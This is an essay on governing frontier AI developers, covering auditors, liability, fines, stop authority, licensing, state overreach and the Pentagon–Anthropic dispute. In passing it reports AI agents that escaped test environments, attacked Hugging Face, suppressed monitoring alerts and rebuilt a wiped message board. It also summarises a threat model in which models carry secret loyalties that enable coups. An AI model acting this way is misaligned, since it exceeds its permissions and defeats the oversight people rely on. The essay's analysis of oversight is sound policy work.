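The European code of practice requires something closer to METR's work. Developers that sign it must give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time to assess their riskiest models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already on the market, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become the norm while evaluators are scarce. However, the AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint its own experts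 to do it.

California has started with a September 2026 law on verifying AI auditors, though it doesn't require developers there to hire them. This is weak for now, but Illinois and the companies that signed the White House accord will need vetted auditors.

Illinois has until 2028 to decide who chooses the auditor. If each developer hires its own, as the law now provides, the state will have the system that produced false readings in Gujarat. Illinois could keep most of the law but have a public body assign auditors from a vetted list, collect the fees, and send a second auditor to recheck some of the results.

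## Sanctions: liability, fines, licences and orders to stop

An auditor can report that a developer has broken its own safety rules, but somebody else has to make the company pay, change or stop. The law can require a company to compensate victims after an accident. It can also set rules in advance and punish companies that break them, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

### Paying for harm afterwards

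The Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared these two methods in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year. The basic case for liability, as he sets it out in *liability for accidents* (2008), needs only a little algebra. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest possible total of

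x + p(x)·h

If the company must pay h whenever it causes an accident, this total is also the company's expected cost, so it will choose the right amount of care without an official telling it how much to take.

According to Shavell, four things decide whether liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

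The best argument for using liability in AI is that a developer knows its own models far better than any agency does. But its knowledge has gaps. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Governments may also know more than developers about who is trying to attack hospitals or build weapons.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, and liability deters such a company less. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. It would save money by not spending $2 billion a year on a precaution that removed the risk entirely.

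One remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers who price the risk properly charge the company for the expected loss in advance. The company won't buy this cover voluntarily, because it has little to lose from a debt it could never pay. But insurers have seen too few AI disasters to price one with confidence, and no insurer could cover a pandemic. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any plant, but Congress also capped their total liability. Shavell also mentions making whoever has some control over the company liable too. For AI, that might mean a large investor or cloud supplier.

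Lawsuits are also uncertain. Hugging Face could identify its attacker because OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests and said so. A hospital attacked by criminals would have to discover that they had used AI, find out whose, and prove that the model made a difference. If only a fraction q of harms leads to a successful claim, damages for a harm h must rise to h/q to preserve the company's incentive to prevent it. If one in four harms leads to a successful claim, a company that did $100 million of harm should pay $400 million. Courts seldom calculate damages this way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes reforms that shift part of the burden of proof to developers, for example by presuming that a system was defective unless its maker shows otherwise. That would help a hospital only if it knew which model the criminals had used.

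Liability has lower running costs, since nobody has to go to court until harm occurs. But the saving is smaller than it looks. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Liability is a reasonable way to deal with lost data or bad medical advice, where the company can pay and the victim knows whom to sue, but it is a poor way to prevent catastrophes. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and companies can escape lawsuits or run out of money.

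Under strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Negligence does not control what Shavell calls the level of activity. A developer that tests each model to the required standard pays nothing for the risk that remains, so the rule gives it no reason to release fewer models or release them more slowly.

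### When breaking the rule pays

Fines raise similar arithmetic, and the figures here are again illustrative. A developer has annual revenue of $100 billion, and the law caps fines at 3 per cent of revenue. It is considering a release without the required safety tests and puts the chance that the regulator will catch it and impose the maximum fine at 30 per cent. The expected cost is

0.30 × 0.03 × $100 billion = $0.9 billion

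The tests would delay the release by a month. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $2 billion during that month and cost $1 billion to run. Releasing early would then earn the developer $1 billion against an expected loss of $0.9 billion, a net gain of $100 million.

To deter the company, the fine would have to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, or $1 billion / 0.3 = $3.3 billion, which is above the cap. The regulator could instead raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, making the expected fine $1.5 billion. Paying for more inspectors may work when the law doesn't allow a higher fine.

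The example assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely do. European law also bases the cap on the previous year's revenue, so if this developer's revenue had just doubled from $50 billion, the expected fine would be only $0.45 billion. But the example leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and managers' consciences, any of which might stop the release. A legislator can't count on them, though, and a developer that fears losing its place at the frontier may value a month at much more than $1 billion.

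### The enforcement ladder

Regulators rarely begin with the maximum fine. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company starts to comply. Starting with persuasion makes sense because most companies will cooperate if officials treat them reasonably, and early punishment can make a cooperative company resentful.

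Persuasion works on reluctant companies only because they know penalties can follow. They can easily ignore warning letters from a regulator that can do nothing else. A regulator whose only power is to close a company is also weak, because nobody believes it would do that over a late report. Regulators need milder penalties as well as the power to close a company.

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had many of these powers over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, but it could not fine banks. After the bank's collapse in March 2023, FINMA reported that it had made 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action. It had also issued reprimands, brought enforcement proceedings and filed criminal complaints. The government arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS over a weekend. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,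 2026) cites the case as a warning that supervisors must use the powers they have, and notes that FINMA never used its strongest one.

FINMA's hesitation was understandable, because closing a bank of that size could have spread panic to other banks. The strongest sanction would have hurt the public as well as the bank, and the bank's managers knew it. An order to withdraw an AI model that hundreds of millions of people use at work would have the same problem. An order not to release the next model would harm the public much less, so a developer has more reason to believe that a regulator would issue it.

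### What authorities can do to AI developers now

Under SB 53, California's transparency law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making false or misleading statements about risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of the text. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

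New York did much the same. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any repeat. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state will also charge large developers for the running costs of its new oversight office.

The developer in the example takes in $1 million about every five minutes. A fine of that size may be fair for a late document, but SB 53 sets the same ceiling for a developer that ignores its own framework and releases a dangerous model.

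| Authority | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| California's attorney general, under unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation, with no overall cap | A court can order changes |
| New York, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
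| US Federal Trade Commission | Generally none for a first offence | It can order a company to end an unfair practice |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older and broader laws to respond to the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and an unfair and deceptive business practice.

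The suit asks for more than SB 53 could provide. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that the state wants $2,500 per violation. A court would decide what counts as one violation, and if it counted a million misled customers separately, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The nuisance claim also lets the state act on a risk to the public before anyone is hurt, which an ordinary claim for damages can't do.

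OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Bonta used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The evidence is fair to use, but other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Bonta could reduce that risk by asking for smaller penalties when a company reports a fault promptly and larger ones when it hides a fault. He also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, which a court can compel it to answer.

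Federal powers are more limited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. The companies must answer, but the FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it would need a separate case to punish anyone. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, considered two other agencies that might handle AI incidents, one that runs export controls and one that tests models. Neither has a mandate to require incident reports or enforce rules about them.

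Two Senate bills from September 2025 would go further. One, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models, bar developers who refuse from releasing them, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. In the example, a month of fines at the minimum rate would come to $30 million, so the ban on release would matter far more. The other, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

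### Europe's first test

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, fine the developer, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. So far it has used only the first of these powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each for information about agents that had escaped from tests, and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or perhaps January.

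The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but couldn't object to a badly built test beforehand. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading would cover the decisions that allowed the escape, so it would do much more to prevent another, but the companies could dispute it more easily in court.

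The Commission's threats may also be less effective because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A developer that expects the US government to defend it has less reason to fear the most severe sanctions.

### Someone who can say stop

Developers have paused training without being ordered to, and decided for themselves what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents misbehaved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

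Proposals for stop authority would move that choice outside the company. Amodei's essay of June 2026 was one of the proposals for a power to block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the evaluators who now work inside developers and ask what they lack compared with bank supervisors. They name three things: pay that the company can't cut off, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act. They propose to add all three:

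- Developers pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to employ a supervisory team inside each company.
- The team takes a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- A person who does not report to the chief executive can stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed environment.

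The last item would have covered part of what went wrong at OpenAI only if someone had noticed in time that the agents were outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, along with a rule for what the reviewers must finish before the next step begins. They admit that these times don't measure safety, because a longer review isn't necessarily a better one.

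They think a contract could create the supervisor before any law does, and they cite a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could suspend or expel them. Statute took over later. The paper is unusually frank about the weaknesses of the plan:

- A developer facing a stop that would waste years of work could leave the contract, reorganise itself or move the work abroad.
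- Whoever signed first would be the only one bound, so the stops should take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed.
- The supervisor would depend on the developer for access, and many people able to do the job have worked for a developer or will do so later.
- A low threshold would halt safe work and a high one would let danger through.
- Personal responsibility might lead people to choose whichever decision was easiest to defend.
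- Nobody can stop what they can't see, or a system that acts faster than people can respond.

The last problem arose at OpenAI. After the company wiped the message board its agents had been using and restarted its tests, the agents built another within days.

The first weakness is the most serious, because a stop matters most when the developer most wants to ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud suppliers and customers could refuse to deal with a company that left. Some might, but the largest suppliers also invest in these companies or compete with them. A contract in which rivals agreed when to hold back their products would also risk an antitrust case. Three of the paper's four contributors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. That is a reason for caution about its record-keeping proposals, but it hardly affects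 the argument for a supervisor.

Licensing would avoid the problem of the developer that walks away. The law would forbid a company to train or release certain models without permission, as it forbids selling a new medicine or opening a bank. The company would have to present its evidence to get a licence, so the regulator would not have to catch it first, and the system would work even for harms the company could not pay for. Refusing or suspending the licence would be the most severe sanction. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed a variant in which governments license private regulators that compete to supervise developers. Unless officials checked the results, developers could pick the most lenient regulator, much as polluting plants in Gujarat picked their auditors.

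### What a stop would cost

Licensing would strengthen the complaint that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that shared services and lighter rules for less capable models would reduce the disadvantage to small developers without removing it. Exempting companies with low revenue protects start-ups, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further laws may be needed. Capability is a better test than revenue, but it is harder to measure.

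Delay can also harm people. If a regulator held back a model that finds flaws in hospital software, hospitals would go on running the flawed software. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit this harm with a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a quick right of appeal, and a published reason whenever someone overrode the supervisor. Developers complain at once when a regulator blocks a harmless model, but people whom a blocked model might have helped rarely know it, and neither do people whom a stop has saved. The regulator should therefore publish and review its decisions not to act as well as its decisions to stop a model.

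Moving abroad would not free a developer from the EU's rules, which apply to models on sale in the EU wherever the developer is based. To escape them, a company would have to give up its European customers. Competitors that were never subject to a rule are a harder problem. If an American regulator blocks a release for a year and a Chinese developer can publish the weights of a comparable model after six months, the block protects the public for only half of that time. A stop of a few weeks to repair a known fault is still worthwhile, but a long one makes sense mainly if other countries also agree to stop.

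Fixed thresholds cause a different kind of trouble. A limit such as 10^26 operations is easy to check, but developers learn to get more capability from the same computation, and a model can become more dangerous without any more training. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Mehta proposes a measure that moves with the way a developer uses a model:

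effective compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independently the model can act, compared with the most independent system in the industry. R, on the same scale, measures how many people and other systems it can reach. For example, a model with C = 10, A = 0.5 and R = 0.2 scores 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. If its developer lets it work unattended and connects it to customers' systems, raising A to 0.9 and R to 0.8, the same model scores 7.2. Higher scores would bring stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, more audits or limits on the speed of release.

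Multiplying by R makes a very capable model in a sealed test environment score as almost harmless, because its R is close to zero. This is dangerous because containment can fail, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in just such an environment when they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta deals with this by setting a minimum value of R for every model above a certain capability, however well its developer says it is contained. The developer has the best information for choosing that minimum but also the strongest interest in a low number, so an outside supervisor would need enough access to choose it independently.

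## When the state is the overseer

A supervisor with enough access to judge a developer's containment, and the power to order a stop, would know the company's secrets and could ruin it. A government supervisor may also want the technology for itself. It could use its power to stop a model to take control of it, or to punish a company that criticises ministers. It could also take a share of the profits. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A government paid like this loses money whenever it refuses a licence on security grounds.

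### Printers who policed the press

In 1557 Queen Mary I gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. The charter reserved most printing in England to the Company's members and let Company officers search printers' premises, seize and burn illegal books, and imprison people who resisted. This gave the Crown, which feared heresy and sedition, a way to police printing without paying for it. Members benefited from the monopoly, and they could use the same searches against anyone who copied their titles.

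From 1586 a printer also needed a churchman's approval for nearly every book, and the Licensing Act of 1662 put a similar system into statute. The Company pursued pirates more keenly than printers of seditious books, because piracy cost it money. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II appointed to supervise the press, complained that the Company could not be trusted to police its own members, some of whom were printing the illegal books.

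The House of Commons refused to renew the Act in 1695. Its reasons were mostly practical and drew on criticisms by the philosopher John Locke. The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and it let the Company hold up harmless books and register other people's work as its own. MPs made no general case for a free press, but their decision created one, and London soon had several new newspapers. The government could still prosecute a printer for seditious libel, but only in court and after publication.

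Booksellers spent the next fifteen years asking Parliament to restore their protection. The Statute of Anne (1710) gave them some of it on new terms. Authors owned the right to print a new book for 14 years, and for another 14 if they were still alive. Two clauses guarded against the old abuses. If the Company's clerk refused to register a book, its owner could secure the same rights by placing a notice in the official Gazette. Anyone who thought a book too expensive could complain to one of several dignitaries, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, senior judges and the heads of Oxford and Cambridge universities. The dignitary could summon the bookseller, ask for "the reason of the dearness" and lower the price. A bookseller who then charged more owed £5 for every copy sold.

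On paper the price clause passes every part of the three-part test, but there is little sign that anyone used it, and Parliament repealed it in 1739. It relied on people as senior as an archbishop to handle complaints about a few shillings, and none of those named had any staff for the work.

### What television cost in Peru

A state can also subvert the people who are supposed to check it. Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He filmed many of the payments and kept signed receipts, presumably to stop the recipients from turning on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), by the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, uses these records to work out how much he paid to undermine each check on the government.

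| Who received bribes | Approximate total per month |
|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000 |
| Television channels | Over $3 million |

Montesinos typically paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times as much as he paid a judge or a politician. The largest single payment, about $1.5 million a month to Channel 4, was five times what all the opposition politicians received together. McMillan and Zoido concluded that television was the check on his power that Montesinos feared most. He largely ignored the serious newspapers, which had few readers.

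The size of a bribe is an imperfect measure of importance. Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed 61 for a majority, so Montesinos had to buy only nine of the 68 other members and could choose the cheapest. He couldn't choose among channels, because any one of them could broadcast to the whole country what the others suppressed. Rich owners also expect larger bribes than judges. So the 100-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the difference, but the way the regime fell suggests that the ranking was right. In September 2000 Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bought, broadcast a video of him handing $15,000 to a congressman. Fujimori called new elections within days and had fled to Japan by November.

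Besides bribery, the government used citizenship law to control television. In 1997 Channel 2 reported on torture and telephone tapping by the security services. Its main owner, Baruch Ivcher, had been born in Israel, and only Peruvian citizens could own a television channel. The government cancelled his citizenship, and minority shareholders took over the channel and accepted money from Montesinos. Peru's law resembled the limits on foreign media ownership in many democracies, but the government could use it to remove an owner because it also decided who was a citizen.

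### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and could not alter a model after handing it over.

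In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he didn't, Hegseth said, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second as essential to it.

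Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March, under two laws. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban, under which defence contractors could still use Claude for their other customers, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

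Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, one case for each law, and the two courts disagreed.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
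| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contracts |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the statute at issue there, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the law they applied concerned only "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude.

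The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and won a large contract anyway, and the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Judge Rita Lin, in California, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the two restrictions had been in the contracts all along without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

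The order of events can't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because both came in the same statement. The Pentagon's own memorandum is better evidence. Its author, Emil Michael, wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". So both the refusal and the publicity seem to have mattered. Lin asked the government to prove that it would have done the same without the publicity, and it could not. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which he would hardly have done if he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

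On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

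### The best case for each side

The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government, rather than its suppliers, should set military policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the budget, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, the armed forces would be bound by their contractors' moral views as well as by the law. Commanders also need to know that a system will work. The Washington majority accepted that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company to ask for an exception, which would be absurd in the middle of a battle. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea had already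 shown that such a private veto was possible.

Anthropic's case begins with a company's ordinary freedom to decide what to sell. It told the Pentagon repeatedly that it would help move the military to another supplier. It also claimed to know better than its customer that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. And it argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit in intelligence work, where the government interprets the law for itself, often in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved the monitoring of some Americans' international communications without warrants.

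These arguments are compatible. An elected government can insist on its terms, and a company can refuse them and lose the contract. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had no good reason to go further and frighten off Anthropic's other customers, more than a hundred of which contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Washington judges were sceptical about the harm to its reputation because its reported valuation had passed $900 billion, but by then Lin had suspended the measures for most of that period.

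The Washington ruling matters for oversight well beyond this contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company for being able to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also count. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that contractors would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. An overseer with that much power over suppliers can skip the lower steps of the enforcement ladder, because a private threat will usually be enough.

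The courts held the government partly to account. Anthropic's lawsuit brought to light the four-page memorandum, which Michael had written three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Under questioning, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that a future update might be poisoned. Lin suspended the measures within a month. But few companies could have afforded the lawsuit, and in April the Washington court refused to suspend the half of the designation it was reviewing. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

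### Approval under unpublished rules

Courts have given much less scrutiny to government control over the release of AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages with the government's approval, and the security framework for such decisions has not been published. In June, the government also ordered the suspension of Mythos 5.

A staged release can be sensible because it gives the people who defend hospitals and banks time to repair their software before attackers get the same model. But outsiders can't tell what the government is testing for. A developer can't design its next model to meet a standard it may not have seen, and a rival can't tell whether officials treated it equally. The public can't tell whether an approval means that a model passed a demanding test or that its maker is on good terms with the White House. In 1695, MPs made the same complaint about a law that prohibited "offensive"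 books without saying what was offensive.

The companies best placed to object also have the most to lose by objecting. A developer has good reason to accept a doubtful condition quietly if it will need approval again next year and saw what happened to Anthropic in February. If it agrees informally to a delay, a court may have no order to review.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of exactly which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But California publishes its threshold for a frontier model, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes what it expects from medical devices while keeping manufacturers' secrets. The government could likewise publish the kinds of danger it tests for, how long a review may take and who makes the decision.

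### Coups that need few people

The worst case is a government, or a faction inside one, that uses AI to escape every check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. Seizing power has always required many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the government running, and they sometimes refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power without their cooperation.

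Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might survive into military use if nobody detects it. And a small group in a government, a company or both could have exclusive access to abilities, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, that are far better than anyone else's.

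Their main proposals are:

- AI systems should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and developers should put this in their usage terms, their published rules for models and their contracts with governments.
- Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and developers should secure the training process so that no small group can tamper with it.
- Developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent parties and publish what their models can do.
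- Military AI should obey the law as well as orders, and no single person should control a large part of it.

The argument is a forecast. Nobody has found a model in use with a secret loyalty of this kind, though a mild, visible version occurred when Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The first danger also depends on armies giving AI systems much more independence than they have now, which is one of the uses Anthropic refused.

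The first proposal now has a legal problem in the United States. Training a model to refuse illegal orders means building in a restriction that the customer can't remove. Under the Washington ruling, a supplier's good intentions are no defence if its training might stop a model from doing something the Pentagon thinks necessary and authorised. A government could write this safeguard into its contracts, but the safeguard matters most under a government that wouldn't, so Congress would have to require it by law.

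### One public project

Some people would end private control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. A single project would have advantages. American companies could no longer race each other, so the project could pause for a safety problem without falling behind a domestic rival. Inspectors would have one project to watch, secrets would need guarding at fewer sites, and the profits could go to the public. Elected officials would make the five decisions that a few executives now make.

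Hadshar and Davidson had argued against combining the American projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought the effects on the international race and on security were uncertain. A merger might persuade China to speed up, and a single project would be a more valuable target for spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. They thought the effect on power was clearer, because one project would give whoever controlled it the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. A merger would also be hard to undo, since a government that owned the only frontier developer would have little reason to create a competitor.

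A public project would still need an overseer, and governments have found it hard to oversee themselves. From 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

An allied project would be safer than a national one, as long as the leading country couldn't decide everything alone. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964, is one model. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. On major questions it also needed partners holding at least another 12.5 per cent, so it could block a decision but not impose one. That arrangement worked for telephone calls and television pictures, but a government might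 be far more tempted to break it for a technology that could decide a war.

Private developers under several overseers seem better than a single public project for now, mainly because merging companies later is easier than splitting up a state monopoly. The case for a public project would be stronger if private developers repeatedly ignored a lawful order to stop.

### Rules for the overseer

These cases suggest four rules for governments that oversee private holders. The first is to publish the criteria. MPs saw in 1695 that "offensive" was too vague, and a government in 2026 can define the risks for which it will delay a model.

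Officials should also give their reasons before they act, or within days in an emergency. Hegseth announced his decision before his department wrote the justification, which made the justification hard to believe.

A company also needs a quick appeal to someone the government can't fire. Secrecy need not prevent this, because the United States already has a court of federal judges that rules on classified requests for surveillance. That court hears mainly from the government, so an AI equivalent should always hear from the developer too. The archbishop's unused power over book prices shows that an appeal body also needs staff, and that the people it protects need to know it exists.

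The last rule is to have several overseers, and the right number of votes depends on the decision. Suppose that three bodies can each act against a developer, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of abusing its power in a given year. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of at least one abuse is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent

If all three must agree, the probability is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. But three bodies that must agree will be slow to stop a model that really is dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to let any one of them order a short pause that lapses unless the others confirm it, and to require agreement for lasting penalties such as a ban on government business. The calculation assumes the bodies are independent. Three agencies whose heads the same president can dismiss are closer to a single body, so at least one vote should belong to a court, Congress or another country.

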